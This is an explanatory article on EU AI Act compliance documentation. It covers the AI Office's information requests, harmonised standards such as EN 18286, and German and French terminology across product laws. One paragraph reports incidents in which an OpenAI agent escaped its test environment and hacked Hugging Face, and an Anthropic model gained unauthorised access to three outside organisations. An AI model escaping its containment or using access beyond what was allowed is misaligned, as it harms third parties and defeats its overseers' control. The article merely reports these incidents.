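The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign voluntarily, includes a form for the information in Annexes XI and XII. Under Article 53(4), providers can rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

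According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the form covers the model's properties, distribution and licensing, intended and acceptable uses, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The list does not include adversarial testing or alignment, so providers of models with systemic risk need more than the form to complete Section 2. The blog also warns that the form requires only categories of data sources, while France's intellectual property office, among others, has considered requiring more detail on where data come from.

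The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses to show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Model providers should give those companies their items without being asked. Providers keep the items for the AI Office and national authorities until the AI Office requests them, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. A German authority would therefore go through the AI Office, although Article 53 lists national authorities as separate recipients.

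The Code officially exists only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which offers AI-generated translations. The European Commission's *Leitlinien zum Umfang der Verpflichtungen für Anbieter von KI-Modellen mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* (2025), its guidelines for the same providers, are available in all 24 official languages. Because the Code's form is in English, it neither repeats nor corrects "Ausrichtung", "organisation" or other German or French terms. It does help with the release date, with one field for the first release through any channel and another for the placing on the EU market. A provider that completes the form in English avoids most translation problems, but the form can't override the German or French text of the Act.

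### How the AI Office has used its powers

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

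The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have drafted their documentation already. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

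More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and went especially to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary of their training content. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this first use of the powers but did not name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

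Two of the recipients were later identified as OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office sent them information requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman had called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

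Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that has only tested a model internally may not yet have to prepare an Annex XI file, so the AI Office could be asking about a model that has none.

If documents don't settle a question, the Commission can examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand whatever access suits the evaluation, including access to the weights and source code. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings in writing. The provider may answer in any official EU language and needs to translate supporting documents only if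 they are not in one. A company in Paris can therefore answer in French and attach an English document without translating it.

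## How the legal wording compares with harmonised standards and other product laws

Annex IV lists what the file must contain but does not specify how detailed it must be. Harmonised standards (harmonisierte Normen; normes harmonisées) are supposed to settle much of that question. Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards, and national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France publish them.

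A finished standard has no special status under the Act until the European Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. Tretow (2026) attributes the "faktische Geltungskraft" (practical force) of these private texts to that publication. Once the reference is published, Article 40(1) requires authorities to presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

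If the hiring company follows a cited standard on data quality, an authority that finds the company's training data unrepresentative can still act, but it has to show why the presumption of conformity is wrong. The company may use its own method instead, but it then has to prove more itself.

### What to write under point 7

Point 7 of Annex IV requires providers to list the harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal of the European Union that they applied in full or in part. A provider that applied none must describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards and technical specifications it used.

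A company should describe its own solution wherever no cited standard covers a requirement, because Article 11 requires the file to show compliance with all the requirements. Read literally, however, the English, German and French versions require a description only if the company applied no standards at all. A company that applied a single standard on a narrow subject could then name that standard and describe nothing else.

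Annex II of the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, offers a better layout. It requires manufacturers to state how they show conformity with each applicable safety and performance requirement. The hiring company could do the same with a table that names a standard or a solution for each of Articles 9 to 15, one per row. The table should cite each standard by its European number and year, such as EN 18286:2026, because DIN and AFNOR add their own prefixes.

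### No standard for the file itself

The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and quality management, but not technical documentation. A table in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, assigns standards to Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, but none to Article 11.

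The quality management standard comes closest to filling the gap. A short clause in the draft requires technical documentation for each AI system, with enough specific information to demonstrate compliance to auditors, notified bodies and authorities. The file may refer to evidence kept elsewhere, so the hiring company could store its test records in an archive and cite them. The file must cover every version of the product. For planned changes, such as retraining every three months, the draft suggests including a step-by-step procedure, limits for accepting test results, and an assessment of the combined effect of successive changes.

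Another table in the draft links this clause only to the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the file before sale and keep it up to date. The table doesn't mention the next subparagraph, which requires the file to contain what Annex IV lists. A provider following the draft would therefore be presumed to have a file and keep it up to date, but the presumption wouldn't cover the file's contents. The published standard may differ, so a provider relying on it should check its version of the table and any restriction in the Commission decision that cites the standard.

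Most of the table concerns Article 17, on quality management. For high-risk systems, however, Article 40(1) provides a presumption of conformity only for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and Article 17 is in Section 3. Read strictly, it would give a quality management standard no effect on its main subject. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment described earlier, supports a wider reading. Its addition to Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that facilitate a presumption for both sections. The wider reading better explains the Commission's decision to cite the standard, but the amendment did not change Article 40(1).

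The lack of a standard for Annex IV could also matter to manufacturers that want to avoid a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Section 2. Article 11 is one of those requirements, so an authority could argue that nobody can use the option yet. However, Annex IV already lists what the file must contain, so a standard would have little to add, and Article 43(3) expressly preserves the manufacturer's choice. This counterargument seems stronger, though a cautious manufacturer would ask its authority first.

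### Which standards exist

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act.

The other standards have taken longer. In October 2025 the two organisations called for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The risk management and cybersecurity standards were still drafts in May 2026, and so was the logging standard that summer. A provider writing its file now can list EN 18286 under point 7, but should check the Official Journal before listing any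 of the others. It has to describe its own solutions for requirements without a cited standard.

### Three languages for the standards, 24 for the law

CEN and CENELEC issue their standards in three official versions, English, French and German. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, has "European Standard" on its cover in all three languages. A national body's translation into another language has the same status as the official versions once the body has notified CEN and CENELEC. Companies in Dresden and Lyon can therefore expect to read both the Act and the standard in their own language, while a company in Lisbon may have the Act in Portuguese but the standard only in English.

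Unlike the Act, the standards also cost money. The Official Journal publishes only their references, and DIN (2026) sells the German and English draft of EN 18286 from EUR 149.80. Yet in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. If the French and German versions of a standard diverge, a court therefore has good reason to compare them, as it would two versions of the Act, but neither version can reduce what the Act requires.

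### "Gestion" and "management"

The table compares the Act's terms with those in the titles of standards. The terms for accuracy come from ISO 5725, an older international standard on measurement.

| English | Act, German | Standards, German | Act, French | Standards, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality management | Qualitätsmanagement | Qualitätsmanagement | gestion de la qualité | management de la qualité |
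| risk management | Risikomanagement | Risikomanagement | gestion des risques | gestion des risques |
| trustworthy, trustworthiness | vertrauenswürdig | Vertrauenswürdigkeit | digne de confiance | confiance |
| cybersecurity | Cybersicherheit | Cybersicherheit | cybersécurité | cybersécurité |
| accuracy | Genauigkeit | Genauigkeit | exactitude | exactitude |

French quality managers know the term "management de la qualité" from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, but Article 17 uses "gestion de la qualité". The catalogue entry for the finished standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses "management". The October 2025 text of the draft also had "management" in its French title, but the edition from the Slovenian standards body had "gestion" and used "loi" (a law or statute) for the Act, which is a "règlement" (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)).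 "Management" and "gestion" mean the same here, so anyone writing a French file need only state once that its "système de management de la qualité" is the "système de gestion de la qualité" of Article 17.

French standards translate "risk management" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard, uses "management du risque", but the French title of the AI draft is "Gestion des risques liés à l'IA", which matches Article 9. The trustworthiness series matches the Act less closely. The French title of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is "Cadre de confiance pour l'IA", which means a framework for trust, whereas the Act's "digne de confiance" means deserving of trust. The German "Vertrauenswürdigkeit" keeps the sense of deserving trust. The French and German titles of CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), both match the Act.

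German has no equivalent of the "gestion" problem, but the German text of the Act contains one slip. Point 3.2 of Annex VII, on the notified body's assessment, once uses "Qualitätssicherungssystem" (quality assurance system) instead of "Qualitätsmanagementsystem" (quality management system). The word may come from older German product laws, which use it for the systems their notified bodies assess. A provider who took it literally might prepare too little, because quality assurance is only one part of quality management under Article 17. But point 3.2 also refers to the requirements of Article 17, which shows that the notified body assesses the whole system.

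### Words that change meaning

Some words appear in both the law and the standards but have different meanings. The draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements and notes that ISO 9001 also includes customer expectations. A company whose hiring tool satisfies its customers may therefore have "Qualität" or "qualité" in the ISO 9001 sense and still fail the new standard.

Another example is "validation", which in the draft means confirming that a system meets the requirements for its intended purpose. According to a note, this has no direct connection with validation datasets, which developers use to tune a model during training. Annex IV refers to both validation procedures and validation data, and the German "Validierung" and French "validation" are as ambiguous as the English. The hiring company should use separate headings for the data it used to tune the model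 and the evidence that the finished tool works for its intended purpose.

The draft also refers to "documented information", the usual term in management standards for the records a company controls, which is broader than the Annex IV file. Article 18 lists the technical documentation and the quality management system documentation as separate items to keep, so a quality manual doesn't replace the file.

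French has a further problem because "fournisseur", the Act's word for a provider, is also the everyday word for a supplier. The draft requires the provider to set criteria for choosing external suppliers, so a careless French translation would have "le fournisseur" choosing "les fournisseurs". German can use "Anbieter" for the provider and "Lieferant" for the supplier. A French file would be clearer if it named the hiring company and called the firm that supplied its language model the "fournisseur du modèle".

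Translating "deployer" should cause less trouble, since the draft copies the Act's definition almost word for word and the translators can take "Betreiber" and "déployeur" from the law. The term for human oversight is less settled. The October 2025 text described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the 2026 draft's title mentions only logging. French standards could still use the Act's "contrôle humain" or a less ambiguous term, such as "supervision humaine".

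Machine-learning engineers may not use the table's terms for accuracy as the Act does. In French they often call accuracy "précision", which is also the name of a different measure, the share of a tool's positive results that are right. Some German writers use "Genauigkeit" for that measure too. If the hiring tool recommends ten candidates and recruiters agree with eight, its precision is 80%, but that figure doesn't measure how many good candidates the tool rejected. Giving the formula beside each figure shows which measure is meant in either language.

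### One file for a product under two laws

For AI in products covered by their own EU safety law, Article 11(2) requires a single file containing both the Annex IV information and the information that law requires. This rule applies to products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I. The 2026 amendment removed only the machinery law from that list, leaving eleven, including those on toys, lifts, cableways and medical devices.

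Other EU product laws don't all use the same term as the AI Act. In German, the Cableway Regulation, (EU) 2016/424, uses "technische Unterlagen", while the Medical Device Regulation uses "technische Dokumentation". The French versions of both use "documentation technique". The best-known exception in French is the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, which uses "dossier technique". A new regulation replaces that directive in January 2027.

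| Law | File, German | File, French | Instructions, German | Instructions, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | technische Dokumentation | documentation technique | Betriebsanleitungen | notice d'utilisation |
| Medical Device Regulation | technische Dokumentation | documentation technique | Gebrauchsanweisung | notice d'utilisation |
| Machinery Directive | technische Unterlagen | dossier technique | Betriebsanleitung | notice d'instructions |

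The Act's German term for "instructions for use" matches the one for machinery, but its French term matches the one for medical devices.

Under the German text of the new rule, companies that turn someone else's system into a high-risk one are entitled to "technische Unterlagen". In cableway law, that term refers to a complete formal file, so its use here is weaker evidence than it first appears that the rule means something less than an Annex IV file.

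If a company in Lyon sells software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, the software is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, which also makes it high-risk under the Act. Its single technical file must contain the clinical evaluation required by medical device law and Annex IV's account of training data and human oversight. Some parts, such as the description of the software, serve both laws. The risk section must also cover risks to fundamental rights, because the Act includes them. If the software misses more fractures in patients from one ethnic group, the file should treat that as possible discrimination as well as a medical danger.

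For German hospitals, the company needs one set of instructions that counts as both the "Gebrauchsanweisung" under medical device law and the "Betriebsanleitungen" under the Act. It can use "Gebrauchsanweisung" on the cover and explain in the file that the document also fulfils the Act's requirement. The company is a "fabricant" or "Hersteller" (manufacturer) under medical device law and a "fournisseur" or "Anbieter" (provider) under the Act, and it should state in the file that these terms refer to the same company.

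The retention periods also differ. Under medical device law, the manufacturer must keep the file for ten years after the sale of the last device covered by the declaration of conformity, or fifteen years for implants. If the company sells the same version from 2029 to 2034, it must keep the file until at least 2044, even if the Act's ten-year period ends sooner.

One assessment covers both laws. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that the 2026 amendment didn't change this procedure and that the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

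A Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 could change that by moving medical devices to Section B, where very little of the Act applies, as Hogan Lovells explains. The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the wider reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, has warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. If the move becomes law, the Lyon company will no longer have to draw up a combined file under Article 11(2).

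That move has already happened for machinery. Until the new Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, a machine with high-risk AI that complies with the standards cited under the Act benefits from a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules.

### What the national guides leave open

TÜV AUSTRIA's template also covers ISO/IEC 42001, so it suits a company seeking several certificates. However, ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. A provider can list it under point 7 of Annex IV as another relevant standard, but this does not create a presumption of conformity.

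In its sheet, Hub France IA expects the standards to settle how much detail the file needs, but the draft of EN 18286 does little to help. It calls for "comprehensive" and "detailed" information without specifying how much is enough. The standards on risk, data and accuracy are more likely to help, since they deal with the evidence itself. CEN and CENELEC also plan a report on how the standards fit together, with an overview of key terms (CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*). The report could help translators, but it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.
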